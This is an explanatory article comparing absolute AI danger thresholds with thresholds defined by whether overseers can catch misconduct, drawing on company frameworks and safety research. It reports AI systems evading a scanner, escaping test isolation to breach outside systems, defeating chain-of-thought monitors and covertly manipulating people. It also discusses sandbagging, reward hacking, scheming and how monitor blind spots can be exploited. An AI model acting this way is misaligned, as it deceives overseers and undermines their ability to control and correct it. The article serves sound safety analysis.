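# Danger thresholds for AI defined relative to overseers rather than as absolute capability levels

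## What is a danger threshold defined relative to overseers?

In AI safety, a danger threshold is a point beyond which a company, regulator or researcher considers an AI model too dangerous to develop or release without extra protection. AI companies began to publish such thresholds in September 2023. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine of them. The most common ones concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

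Some researchers and companies set the danger threshold for an AI at the point where its overseers' checks stop working. Its overseers are all the people, procedures, software tools and other AI systems that check its work and conduct. An absolute capability threshold depends only on the model, but this one also depends on the overseers, so the same model can be safe in a company that watches it closely and dangerous in one that does not.

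### Alignment and oversight

An AI model is aligned, roughly, when it does what people want. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) calls a language model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as a little more training on good examples, would make it perform well. It calls the model misaligned if it has that capability but still performs poorly when simply asked to do the task. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines an aligned system as one that behaves as intended and stays responsive to human oversight.

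Developers try to align models mainly through training. The model answers a question or carries out a task, and an evaluator (an overseer that tests a model or grades its outputs) judges the result with a label, a reward signal or a written critique. Training then makes outputs like the highly graded ones more likely. The developers' intentions reach the model only through these judgements, so if the evaluators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the model will learn to give confident wrong answers. Bowman and colleagues use the term "scalable oversight" for supervision that stays reliable even when models outperform their supervisors on most of the relevant skills.

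Once a model is in use, a different kind of overseer takes over. This is a monitor, usually also an AI model, that reads what the working model does and flags misconduct. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes OpenAI's monitoring system of October 2026, which has several layers. Detectors that need little computation scan the model's internal activity, a reviewing model reads its recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent reconstructs suspicious cases. OpenAI also runs monitors during training and testing, because a model with access to tools and networks can do damage there too.

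### The two definitions

An absolute threshold sets the danger line at a stated level of AI capability, regardless of who oversees the AI. If C(A) is the capability of model A at some task, the model counts as dangerous once C(A) exceeds a fixed value c. For example, under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches one of the critical levels when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. To check whether a model has reached that level, Google has to study the model and the researchers it would replace, but not the quality of Google's monitors.

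An overseer-relative danger threshold is the point at which a given overseer can no longer reliably detect or stop an AI's misconduct. It is set on the probability that overseer O would miss a stated kind of misbehavior if model A engaged in it. The model counts as dangerous under O once that probability exceeds a chosen value p. The probability changes whenever the company hires better reviewers or switches off a monitor, even if the model's capability, C(A), stays the same. Because the probability is conditional on misbehavior, it doesn't measure how likely the model is to misbehave, so a perfectly well-behaved model can be past the threshold if it *could* get away with misconduct.

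The clearest published threshold of this kind was in the 2025 edition of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which had two levels for what Google called instrumental reasoning. At Level 1, a model had enough situational awareness (the ability to work out and use relevant details of its deployment) and stealth to get round basic oversight. Without further protection, Google could not rule out that such a model would significantly undermine human control. The remedy was an automated monitor that read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts. A model reached Level 2 when even this monitoring could not detect or rule out the danger. The boundary between the levels was therefore the point at which one particular overseer failed, and for models beyond it Google offered only further research. The 2026 edition keeps the Level 1 wording almost unchanged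 but has no counterpart to Level 2 among its capability levels.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains both absolute thresholds and thresholds relative to overseers. Its cyber tiers depend on capability. A model reaches the top tier if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. The top tier for loss of control combines an absolute condition, that the model surpasses the most expert humans in most complex projects, with a relative one, that it is stealthy enough that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, apart from those for AI self-improvement.

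A threshold is "absolute" here if it does not depend on the overseer, though it often includes some other comparison. OpenAI's tier for biological and chemical weapons, for example, measures how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' cyber thresholds and classifies OpenAI's as capability-based and Google's as outcome-based, because Google's depends on how much expected harm the model adds compared with a world without generative AI. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's "High" level without triggering Google's threshold. Neither threshold depends on whether a monitor would notice the model misbehaving.

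A company can use both kinds of threshold. Google defines its critical levels as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk without protective measures, and it separately assesses how much risk remains once the measures are in place. An absolute threshold then determines when the company must examine a model, while an overseer-relative test of whether its defences would catch the model helps determine whether it may proceed. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as METR quotes it, leaves room for both because it requires risk tiers defined in terms of model capabilities and allows developers to add other suitable measures.

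### Two ways for alignment to break

People sometimes say that alignment "breaks" once an AI outmatches its overseers. This can mean that training goes wrong because evaluators reward bad work that looks good, or that an already misaligned model acts without anyone catching it.

Reward hacking is the standard example of the training problem. OpenAI defines it as finding ways to receive high rewards in training without achieving the intended outcome. Suppose a model's task is to write a program, and the evaluator checks only whether the program passes a set of tests. A model that tampers with the tests gets full marks, and training makes it more likely to tamper next time. Its overseers thus unknowingly train it to be misaligned, even if it has no secret plan.

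The failure to catch a misaligned model is linked to what researchers call scheming. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda, and compares the model to a stock trader who breaks the law and covers his tracks. To an observer, he looks as lawful as an honest trader and more effective. The problem is the same whether the misalignment came from bad grading or from something like the "sharp left turn", Nate Soares's hypothesis that an AI's capabilities will at some point generalise widely while its alignment does not.

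These failures call for different strengths in an overseer. An evaluator judges many outputs, and systematic errors do the most damage. Careless graders make mistakes that partly cancel out, but graders who consistently prefer polished work with hidden flaws can teach the model to produce it. A monitor has to catch rare and possibly deliberate acts by a model that may know it is being monitored. A company could be good at evaluation and bad at monitoring, or the reverse, so there is no reason to expect the two danger thresholds to fall at the same capability level.

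Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* makes a similar distinction. More capable models are more likely to become seriously misaligned without anyone noticing, and they are also better at causing harm if they are misaligned, for example by sabotaging safety research or escaping the company's control. Redwood expects serious misalignment to become plausible (a chance above 5%) substantially before models have the abilities and access that would make the overall risk comparably high. It is less confident in this forecast for a future in which people can still read a model's chain of thought. If the forecast is right, the training problem would usually come first.

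Both problems can also appear in a single model. Cotra (2023), in *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, imagines a company that trains a coding model on quick reviews and finds that the model still behaves well under much more careful ones. The model may have simply learned to behave well, or it may have learned how good the best available review is and behave well only where that review could catch it. Cotra says the second possibility is less of a problem if the company gives the model only work that the company can check. It becomes dangerous when the company trusts the model with work it can't check.

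### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model makes five attempts to send confidential files out of a company. The attempts are independent, so whether the overseer catches one doesn't affect its chance of catching the others. The company considers the model dangerous if the overseer has more than a 1% chance of missing all five.

An overseer that catches each attempt with probability 0.9 misses each with probability 0.1, so it misses all five with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If the overseer instead catches each attempt with probability 0.4, the chance of missing all five is 0.6⁵, or about 0.078. The same model, with the same skills and plan, is far below the line under the first overseer and well above it under the second. An overseer that caught each attempt with probability 0.6 would put the model almost exactly on the line.

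This calculation treats the overseer as successful if it catches even one attempt, which makes sense if the first catch leads the company to shut the model down before it does any damage. If a single stolen file would be a disaster, the company should care about the chance that *at least one* attempt gets through, which for the better overseer is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. To bring this below 1%, an overseer would have to catch each attempt with a probability of about 0.998. An overseer-relative threshold therefore needs to specify whether the overseer fails by missing one attempt or only by missing all of them.

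Assuming independence understates the risk, because overseers have blind spots. Suppose the figure of 0.9 comes from ten equally common kinds of attempt, of which the overseer always catches nine and never catches the tenth. A model that picks one kind at random and uses it five times has a one in ten chance of never being caught. That is ten thousand times the figure above and ten times what the company allows. A model that has worked out which kind the overseer misses will escape every time.

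OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that worked on tasks for very long periods. When a scanner blocked one of its actions, the model disguised the material the scanner was looking for and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get round the scanner. OpenAI concluded that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions and can learn the blind spots of an approval system. In the example, the fifth attempt may therefore be much harder to catch than the first.

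The same caution applies to several overseers in a row. Two monitors with similar training may well miss the same things, so multiplying their chances of failure together could understate the risk that both fail. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) adds that day-to-day variation in operations can gradually erode the independence of safeguards. Anterola and colleagues, whose model of cyber risk multiplies the chances of success at each stage of an attack, say they neglect correlation between stages to keep the model simple.

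Dependence can occasionally help the overseer, because five actions that look harmless one at a time may look suspicious together. After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole course of the model's work, then replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the earlier ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

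### What an overseer consists of

The worked example measures rates of detection, not intelligence, and these rates depend on a good deal besides skill. A threshold defined relative to overseers is therefore about more than whether the AI is cleverer than the people who watch it.

An overseer's skill and time both matter. Bowman and colleagues describe well-meaning people who understand a task but cannot reliably check a model's work without help, because they lack some crucial skill or piece of knowledge. Cotra grades code reviewers by how well they know the code base, from not at all to thoroughly, and by how long they spend, from one minute to an expert programmer's ten hours. An expert with one minute may be a worse overseer than an ordinary colleague with an afternoon.

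Information is what the overseer can see, which may be only the final answer or may also include the chain of thought, tool use and the model's internal activity. How much the overseer can see depends partly on the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out. This property is called monitorability. If a new version of a model writes down less of its reasoning, the overseer becomes less effective even if the overseer itself hasn't changed.

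Time also matters after detection. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* notes that delays in monitoring and intervention can make an otherwise valid control ineffective. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity, and expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A model that could do its damage in ten minutes might finish before this overseer could stop it, even if the monitors noticed everything it did.

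Oversight also depends on tools and the computing power to run them. OpenAI's investigating agent can run code in an isolated environment to check suspected problems, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring in August 2026 used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Finally, the number of staff limits how many alerts a company can investigate. If it makes its detectors more sensitive, each extra false alarm takes up time that staff could spend on a real one.

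A threshold defined relative to an overseer gives no protection when the overseer is not running. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models got round the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news article, reports that OpenAI had no monitors for misaligned conduct active in the tests where this began. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring switched on, the system raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*,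 that was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

The replay is close to a real version of the worked example, with the same conduct under two different overseers. It is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI ran it itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared. A live model might also have changed its behaviour in response to the monitor, which a recording cannot do.

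## Why would the line depend on overseers rather than on a fixed level of capability?

Developers rely on overseers' judgements to shape and correct a model, such as an evaluator's grades in training and a monitor's alerts in use. These judgements help only while they are accurate, so that work the evaluator rates highly is good and conduct the monitor lets through is harmless. Their accuracy depends on the overseer as well as the AI. Advocates of overseer-relative thresholds therefore argue that the danger line should follow the capability gap, the difference in capability between an AI and its overseer on the task of oversight. A line at a fixed level of AI capability would be too strict for some overseers and too lax for others.

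### How well the argument holds up

Developers steer models through overseers' judgements almost by definition, since anything that checks an AI's work counts as an overseer, including a set of automatic tests. But overseers don't judge everything a model learns. Language models learn a great deal by predicting ordinary text before anyone grades their answers, and a model could also pick up skills during use that no evaluator ever saw.

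Training can align a model even if its developer can't accurately judge all of its work. The developer can grade the model on tasks the developer can check and hope that the lessons carry over to the rest. If they don't carry over, even flawless grades on the checkable tasks won't be enough. But a developer that can't judge the harder work has no direct way to find out whether the lessons carried over, which is a good reason to treat the failure of oversight as a danger point.

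The weakest step is the one from accuracy to the gap. A chess program plays moves that no human can reliably check, and nobody considers it dangerous, because all it can do is play chess. The risk from a model depends on how likely it is to misbehave, how likely its overseer is to miss this, and how much damage would follow. As a rough formula,

risk = m × q × h,

where m is the probability that the model attempts something harmful, q is the probability that the overseer misses the attempt, and h is the harm if it does. An overseer-relative threshold is a limit on q. Suppose two models both have m = 0.1 and q = 0.5, but undetected misconduct would cost $1,000 in one case and $100 million in the other. The expected losses are $50 and $5 million, although both models are equally good at getting past their overseers.

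An AI's ability to deceive its overseers matters a great deal only if the AI can do enough harm, so the relative view also needs a minimum capacity for harm. The word "gap" can also mislead, since a constant gap need not mean a constant q. If a model and its reviewer both become better programmers, but the model's programs grow from a hundred lines to a million, the reviewer may well miss more than before.

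### The sharp left turn

Soares predicts in the 2022 post *A central AI alignment problem* that an AI will at some point start to perform well far outside the situations it met in training, but that its alignment will not carry over in the same way. Its capabilities would be enough to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology and to threaten the whole world more or less by itself. On this account, alignment fails because of how capabilities generalise, and the overseers' skill plays no part in causing the failure.

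His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left the most descendants, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire, which served that end well enough at the time. When humans later became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, but invented condoms and kept enjoying good food for its own sake. Their abilities, meanwhile, generalised far enough to land people on the moon, without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

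Soares explains the difference with what he calls an attractor well. Many kinds of training teach an AI the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking because these lessons share a simple logical structure, just as the same arithmetic applies to apples and money. Almost any training therefore pulls the AI towards general competence. But this competence can serve many different goals, and Soares sees no comparable pull towards the ones its developers prefer. Greater competence may even undo earlier training. An AI can pursue almost any goal better if nobody switches it off, so a more capable AI has a reason to get round its training to accept shutdown.

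If Soares is right, a stronger overseer who evaluated AIs better probably wouldn't prevent this. He imagines a company called OpenMind whose AI lets its operators remove it from games and answers moral questions correctly. The evaluations of this behavior are accurate, but problems arise later, in situations that nobody evaluated. Soares expects AIs to score increasingly well on measures of alignment before the turn, which would give their developers a false sense of security.

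In a follow-up post on other researchers' plans, Soares considers an evaluator that can judge the consequences of every action well. An imagined critic argues that each step of training would then make the AI a little more capable and a little better aligned, so the developers could continue until it was both. Soares replies that this assumes all the AI's gains in capability come from training. He expects many to come from elsewhere, as people today owe much of what they can do to culture and textbooks rather than their genes, and those gains would not make the AI better aligned.

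He also considers using a second AI as the overseer. Developers would train it alongside the first AI to read the first AI's internal activity and report what the first AI knows, including whether it is contemplating deception. He thinks the first AI's concepts might become unreadable to the overseer just when the first AI's capabilities jump. If the overseer does keep pace, it has presumably become just as capable, and the developers then have to explain why it still reports honestly. This is also a problem for the relative view, because a company that closes the gap by building a stronger AI overseer may have moved the alignment problem to the overseer.

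Soares supports more work on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and says that better tools would put people in a better position. But he thinks such tools could solve the problem only if they still worked on difficult concepts after the turn, the AI's design happened to make it easy to aim, and the tools gave developers a deep enough understanding to aim it.

His argument is stronger against evaluators than against monitors. Even if no grading scheme can make alignment survive the turn, a monitor might still notice the first bad actions, and the company could then stop the AI. Whether an overseer-relative threshold helps depends on how fast the AI's capabilities grow. If they grow over many months, some overseers will fail long before others, and a company gains a lot from having a good one. If they jump in a short time, the AI may pass the limits of every available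 overseer at nearly the same time. The threshold would still be correct as a definition, but it would give no more warning than a fixed level of capability.

The evolutionary analogy can't show how much a better overseer would help. Natural selection favored early humans who left more surviving descendants, regardless of what those humans wanted, so it was a very crude evaluator. Soares grants that people, who can foresee the problem and change their training methods, have a better chance. A commenter on his post noted that any solution to alignment will exploit some difference between AI development and evolution, so the analogy alone can't show which plans would fail. The same commenter asked why an AI should become coherent in pursuing goals, for example by avoiding shutdown, before or around the time it becomes superhuman at science. If scientific skill came well before, people could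 for a time use very capable AIs to improve oversight.

Quintin Pope and Steven Byrnes have replied to Soares at greater length. Soares concedes that people who doubt his view will probably keep doubting it until it is too late.

### Redwood's three reasons

Redwood Research gives three reasons why the risk from misalignment rises with capability: serious misalignment becomes more likely, companies use the AIs more widely and give them more access, and the AIs become better at causing harm. A threshold defined relative to overseers could capture the risk from whichever of these factors depend on the overseer.

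The growing chance of misalignment depends partly on the overseer. Redwood attributes the increase mainly to opaque reasoning, which is thinking that leaves no readable trace. AIs that are better at opaque reasoning are more likely to end up deceiving their developers and working against them, without anyone detecting the problem or training it out. Redwood also expects new capabilities to come increasingly from sources such as reinforcement learning on very long tasks, and from designs in which the AI passes its thoughts along in a form people can't read. These training and design choices affect how likely a model is to become misaligned, whoever oversees it. But the overseer determines whether anyone notices in time, and a tool that could decode the opaque reasoning would lower the risk without making the model less capable.

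A company can weaken its overseers by using an AI more widely, even if the capability gap stays the same. Redwood notes that people now limit what AIs can do and check their outputs, especially where mistakes would be serious. It expects companies to give future AIs much more access and run them autonomously at massive scale, because this will be very productive. Suppose a team of reviewers can read 1,000 actions a day. If the AI takes 2,000 actions a day, they can read half of them, but if it takes 100,000, they can read only 1%. The model would get the same score on a capability test in both cases, because it hasn't changed.

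Redwood divides the growing ability to cause harm into sabotage during assigned work, escape from the company's control, and takeover after an escape. How capable an AI must be to sabotage or escape depends on what the company's overseers would notice, and Redwood says that control techniques (safeguards meant to hold even if the AI is working against the company) might raise the level needed for escape. An escaped AI would still have to outcompete humanity to take over the world, which Redwood stresses would be hard even if the company had been as reckless as possible. The company's monitors can't affect that stage, so a fixed level of capability, or one relative to society's defences as a whole, is a better threshold for it.

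Redwood also guesses how large the risk is at different levels of AI research automation. For AIs that make AI research and development three times as fast, it guesses a risk roughly as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The guess rises to about 5% for AIs that make it ten times as fast, and to 25% for AIs only just capable of automating the work fully, so that humans no longer add much. "As bad as" means that one would be willing to trade the risk for that chance of a takeover, so the figures can also include lesser disasters.

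Redwood calls these guesses very uncertain and sensitive to the exact properties of the AIs. They describe risk that is "basically unmitigated", meaning that the company makes no specific effort against serious misalignment that isn't obvious, though it still takes measures that are useful for other reasons. With oversight held roughly fixed, it makes sense to attach a risk to each level of capability. The guesses rise twentyfold and then fivefold from one level to the next, so they support the idea that capability matters a great deal. But they don't include an estimate of how much a good overseer would reduce the risk, which the case for a relative threshold depends on.

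### The thresholds in OpenAI's and Google's frameworks

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows what happens when a model crosses an absolute threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish when given only a general goal. Neither condition depends on how many monitors OpenAI has.

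On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model it was placing at this level. It had used automated benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra got a perfect score on one benchmark of known flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another version from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process.

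Overseers became relevant once OpenAI decided that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI's safeguards then had to stop malicious users and also detect and contain harmful actions Astra might take on its own. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, strengthened its monitoring, and concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. The absolute threshold triggered the extra work, but OpenAI based the release decision on its judgement of how well the safeguards suited Astra.

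OpenAI based that judgement partly on Astra's behaviour. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra is less inclined to misbehave in such situations (m in the formula above). The tests provide little evidence about q, the chance that a monitor would miss Astra's misbehaviour if it occurred, and q also depends on how readable Astra's reasoning is. OpenAI says that such safeguards can't replace good alignment as capabilities increase.

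Google's thresholds for misalignment have moved in the other direction, from the overseer towards the model. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added an approach to deceptive alignment, its term for the risk that an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control. The approach aimed to detect when models might become able to do this if no safeguards were in place. The September 2025 edition of Google's framework contained the two instrumental reasoning levels, the higher of which depended on monitoring failing. Google labelled both levels illustrative and recommended no security measures for either.

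The current version, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026 and replaces them with one level, called "Stealth and Situational Awareness". Google classes it as a "tracked" level, a new category for risks of significant but not severe harm. The two higher levels for misalignment now concern AI research. A model reaches the lower one once Google has used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. Both research levels were in the 2025 edition, but as a separate category of risk.

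Google still asks, less formally, whether its defences would hold against a dangerous model. When a model reaches one of the research levels, Google requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. This argument may draw on how effective the protective measures are relative to the model's capabilities.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against the tracked level. In a passage quoted by the AI commentator Zvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it can't rule out that the model, without protective measures, is approaching this level. Zvi also reports that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its chain of thought when it has a motive to, though this makes it worse at hard tasks. Such a result would have been directly relevant to the higher of the two 2025 levels, but it wouldn't have shown that Argon had reached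 that level, because a model that can beat a monitor in a test can't necessarily undermine human control. Under the 2026 edition, Google can consider the result in its overall assessment, but it no longer has a specific level that the result would count towards.

### A safety case from inability

In 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind could still argue that the models of the time were not capable enough for scheming to be a serious danger. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* builds a safety case on this inability. Its main claim is that a model could not cause severe harm *even if it was misaligned*. If that is true, the developer doesn't have to show that the model is aligned or that a special monitor would catch it scheming.

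On this argument, a model would need two abilities to cause severe harm by scheming. The first is basic situational awareness, so that it understood its surroundings well enough to choose an effective plan. The second is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, which the researchers define as the 95th percentile, so that it could carry out the plan without anyone catching it. A model that lacks either ability is safe on this argument, so the developer needs to show only that one of them is missing.

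The researchers wrote five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In the stealth tests, a model had an official task but also had to do a secret one despite some form of oversight. The researchers told the models to reason stealthily or break rules where necessary, so the tests measured ability rather than inclination. The safety case holds for a model that passes either fewer than four stealth tests or fewer than nine situational awareness tests.

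The researchers tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best results for any single model were two of the five stealth tests and three of the eleven situational awareness tests, so the case held comfortably on both counts. The researchers' table shows at least one pass on three stealth tests, because Gemini 2.5 Deep Think passed one that the other models failed, but the rule applies to each model separately.

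Phuong and colleagues chose the pass marks partly for convenience. For stealth, they compared the models with the better half of their human participants instead of the top 5%, because some tests had only five participants. For situational awareness, a model passed a test if it succeeded in more than 20% of attempts. They call the exact numbers somewhat arbitrary, but the other choices they checked would have put the best counts between one and three for stealth and between two and four for situational awareness, still short of the limits.

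A more serious weakness is that the researchers took no precautions against sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. An inability case is especially vulnerable to sandbagging because it relies on low scores as evidence of safety. The researchers also put more effort into drawing out the abilities of the Gemini models than those of the other models, and say they are less confident in the results for the other models.

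Phuong and colleagues base the level of stealth an AI would need on the oversight it would face. They assume that companies will oversee AIs about as well as they oversee human employees, with measures such as code review and security monitoring. They reason that these measures have historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. If AIs are similar to people in the relevant ways, only an AI as stealthy as those people could succeed.

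The threshold is therefore fixed only because the researchers assume a fixed level of oversight. If a company let an AI write so much code that nobody could review it, the AI would need less stealth to do harm, and the safety case could fail even though its scores were the same. With much better monitoring, the company might be able to tolerate a higher score. The researchers acknowledge that differences between AIs and employees could make their estimate wrong.

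One test shows how far human overseers can fall short. Participants had to choose between two job applicants with the help of an assistant that was secretly trying to make them pick the weaker one. In the assistant's role, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without arousing suspicion in 45% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 43%. Human researchers in the same role did so in 32%, though the difference was not statistically significant. With a neutral assistant or none, almost all participants chose correctly.

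The researchers found no sophisticated strategy behind this. They concluded that people under time pressure are surprisingly easy to influence, and that AIs benefit from answering quickly and knowing more about the case. When they made Gemini 2.5 Pro answer more slowly, it succeeded without being suspected eight percentage points less often. The model was just as skilled at persuasion, but the participants were slightly better able to resist it. This supports the relative view, although hurried participants in an experiment are a weak stand-in for a company's trained security staff.

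### Absolute and relative thresholds as rules

A threshold that describes the danger accurately can still make a poor rule if regulators can't check it or companies can evade it.

Absolute thresholds are easier to check. An outside body with access to a model can run the same tests on it as on every other developer's model and compare the scores. To check an overseer-relative threshold, the body would also need to see the developer's monitors, records, staffing and response times. Much of this is confidential, and it can change from week to week.

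The developer also has a motive to overstate how good its overseers are, because a better result for the monitor may allow the developer to release a more capable model. Overestimates can go unnoticed for a long time, since the monitor raises no alert for misconduct it misses. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the current Google framework, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the continued reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. That criticism matters more when a company judges its own defences than when it reports a benchmark score that others could reproduce.

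Absolute thresholds can be harder to compare across developers than they look. Google's level for full automation of AI research refers to Google's own research teams, so a model might reach that level at Google but not at a company with different researchers. A developer can also get a low score by making little effort to bring out its model's abilities, and a model that recognises a test might perform below its ability on its own.

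An absolute capability threshold is a worse guide to risk than one defined relative to overseers. Under an absolute threshold, companies get no credit for good oversight and no warning if their oversight deteriorates. In OpenAI's tests in July 2026, no monitors for misaligned conduct were running, and a capability score could not have revealed their absence.

A fixed level is more useful when someone steals a model or its developer releases it openly, because the model keeps its capabilities but the developer can no longer monitor it. Google recommends stronger protection against theft for models that reach its AI research levels, partly because theft makes it more likely that someone will use a model without adequate control.

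Google can also accept its security for a model if that security matches or exceeds what other companies apply to models with similar capabilities or risks. If every company measured itself against the others, this standard could weaken across the industry even if nobody had become better at catching misconduct.

### A combined rule

The two kinds of threshold can work together if a fixed capability score triggers a new test of the overseer. Once a model reaches a set score on standard capability tests, the company has to estimate the probability that its overseer would miss a stated kind of misconduct by this model. The company may go ahead only if that probability is no higher than a set maximum. It can make this estimate with a control evaluation, in which a model is told to act against its overseers to measure how often they would catch it.

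Suppose p is 1% and a company's monitor misses 0.3% of violations by a model that scores 50, 0.8% by one that scores 60 and 3% by one that scores 70. If the trigger is 50 and the company repeats the test with every ten-point rise, it will find out before release that the monitor misses too many of the third model's violations. If the trigger is 75, it will release that model without a test. Another company, whose monitor misses 4% at a score of 50, would have to improve the monitor before using even the first model.

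The trigger therefore has to be low enough that even the weakest overseer likely to be used is adequate for models below it. But a very low trigger makes companies run many expensive tests on harmless models. Redwood makes a related point about what it calls trustedness evaluations, which are capability tests for whether a model could plausibly be seriously misaligned. It expects these evaluations to raise the alarm before most of the risk is present. It also expects that by the time the risk is huge, AIs will be so obviously powerful that people will be much easier to persuade to take burdensome measures.

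Redwood also sees the same tests as a way to decide which weaker models a company can trust when it sets up safeguards against stronger ones. If one of these weaker models serves as the monitor, the overseer's capability also has an absolute limit. The monitor has to be capable enough to catch misconduct but limited enough that the company can rule out that it is a schemer.

Because q can rise while S stays the same, a capability trigger alone isn't enough to decide when to repeat the test. A company would also need to retest when it replaces a monitor, gives the model access to new systems, cuts the staff who investigate alerts, or trains a version that writes down less of its reasoning.

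Google already applies parts of this rule. Once a model reaches the Stealth and Situational Awareness level, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk, and if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring. It also sets "alert thresholds" slightly before its critical levels, so that a model is less likely to pass a critical level between assessments, and it may move these thresholds if progress speeds up.

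But Google's version is looser than the combined rule. Its assessment "may" take its defences into account, along with the model's capabilities and inclinations. Google can also accept the risk at this level if it judges the model very unlikely to have dangerous inclinations, without showing that its monitors would catch the model misbehaving. It sets no maximum for the probability that the monitors miss misbehaviour, and says that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. A developer would find it harder to overstate how well its overseers work if it stated a maximum and had an outside team play the part of the misbehaving model.

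The combined rule still relies on the score to show when a model has become more dangerous. A model that sandbagged the capability tests could stay below the trigger, so the company would never test its overseer against it. The score would also miss a sharp left turn if the gains came from what the model learned in use after its last test. To guard against both, a company could test its overseers at regular intervals whatever the model's score, though this would mean doing some of the testing that a trigger is meant to avoid.

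## Can the gap between an AI and its overseer be written as a number?

The control evaluation in the combined rule gives a result only for the AI and overseer it tests. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) looked for a formula that would also cover untested pairs. They note that US regulators set numerical limits for other dangerous technologies, such as less than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for aircraft. Plans to have AIs oversee stronger AIs have mostly lacked such figures.

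Engels and colleagues could put a number on the capability gap for only one kind of oversight at a time. The numbers vary widely between kinds of oversight, and they depend on more than the general capabilities of the AI and its overseer.

### Ratings for the overseer and the AI

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between an overseer (the "Guard") and an AI that tries to get past it (the "Houdini"). One side wins each game. They had language models play both roles against each other, recorded how often each overseer won, and gave each model an Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win.

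If E_G is the overseer's rating and E_H is the AI's, the overseer wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

The difference E_H − E_G is the capability gap, since both ratings measure skill at the oversight game. At a gap of 0, the power of ten is 1 and the overseer wins 50% of the time. At a gap of 200 it is about 3.2, which gives 24%, and at a gap of 400 it is 10, which gives 1/11, or 9%. An overseer 400 points ahead wins 91% of the time. The numbers 10 and 400 are chess conventions. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change any win probability.

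In these terms, the chance that the overseer misses an attempt (q in the earlier formula for risk) is 1 − P. A company that accepts a 1% chance of failure needs an overseer about 800 points ahead of the AI. Each tenfold cut in that chance takes roughly another 400 points, so a failure rate of one in 100,000 attempts requires a lead of about 2,000. An overseer-relative threshold can therefore lie well below the point where the AI matches its overseer, since by then the AI wins half the games.

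A single rating for each role doesn't show blind spots. An overseer with a blind spot could still earn a high rating against a varied set of opponents.

### From general capability to skill at oversight

To forecast how a future model will do, Engels and colleagues had to relate a model's rating in a game to its general capability. They measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They expected the relationship to have three parts.

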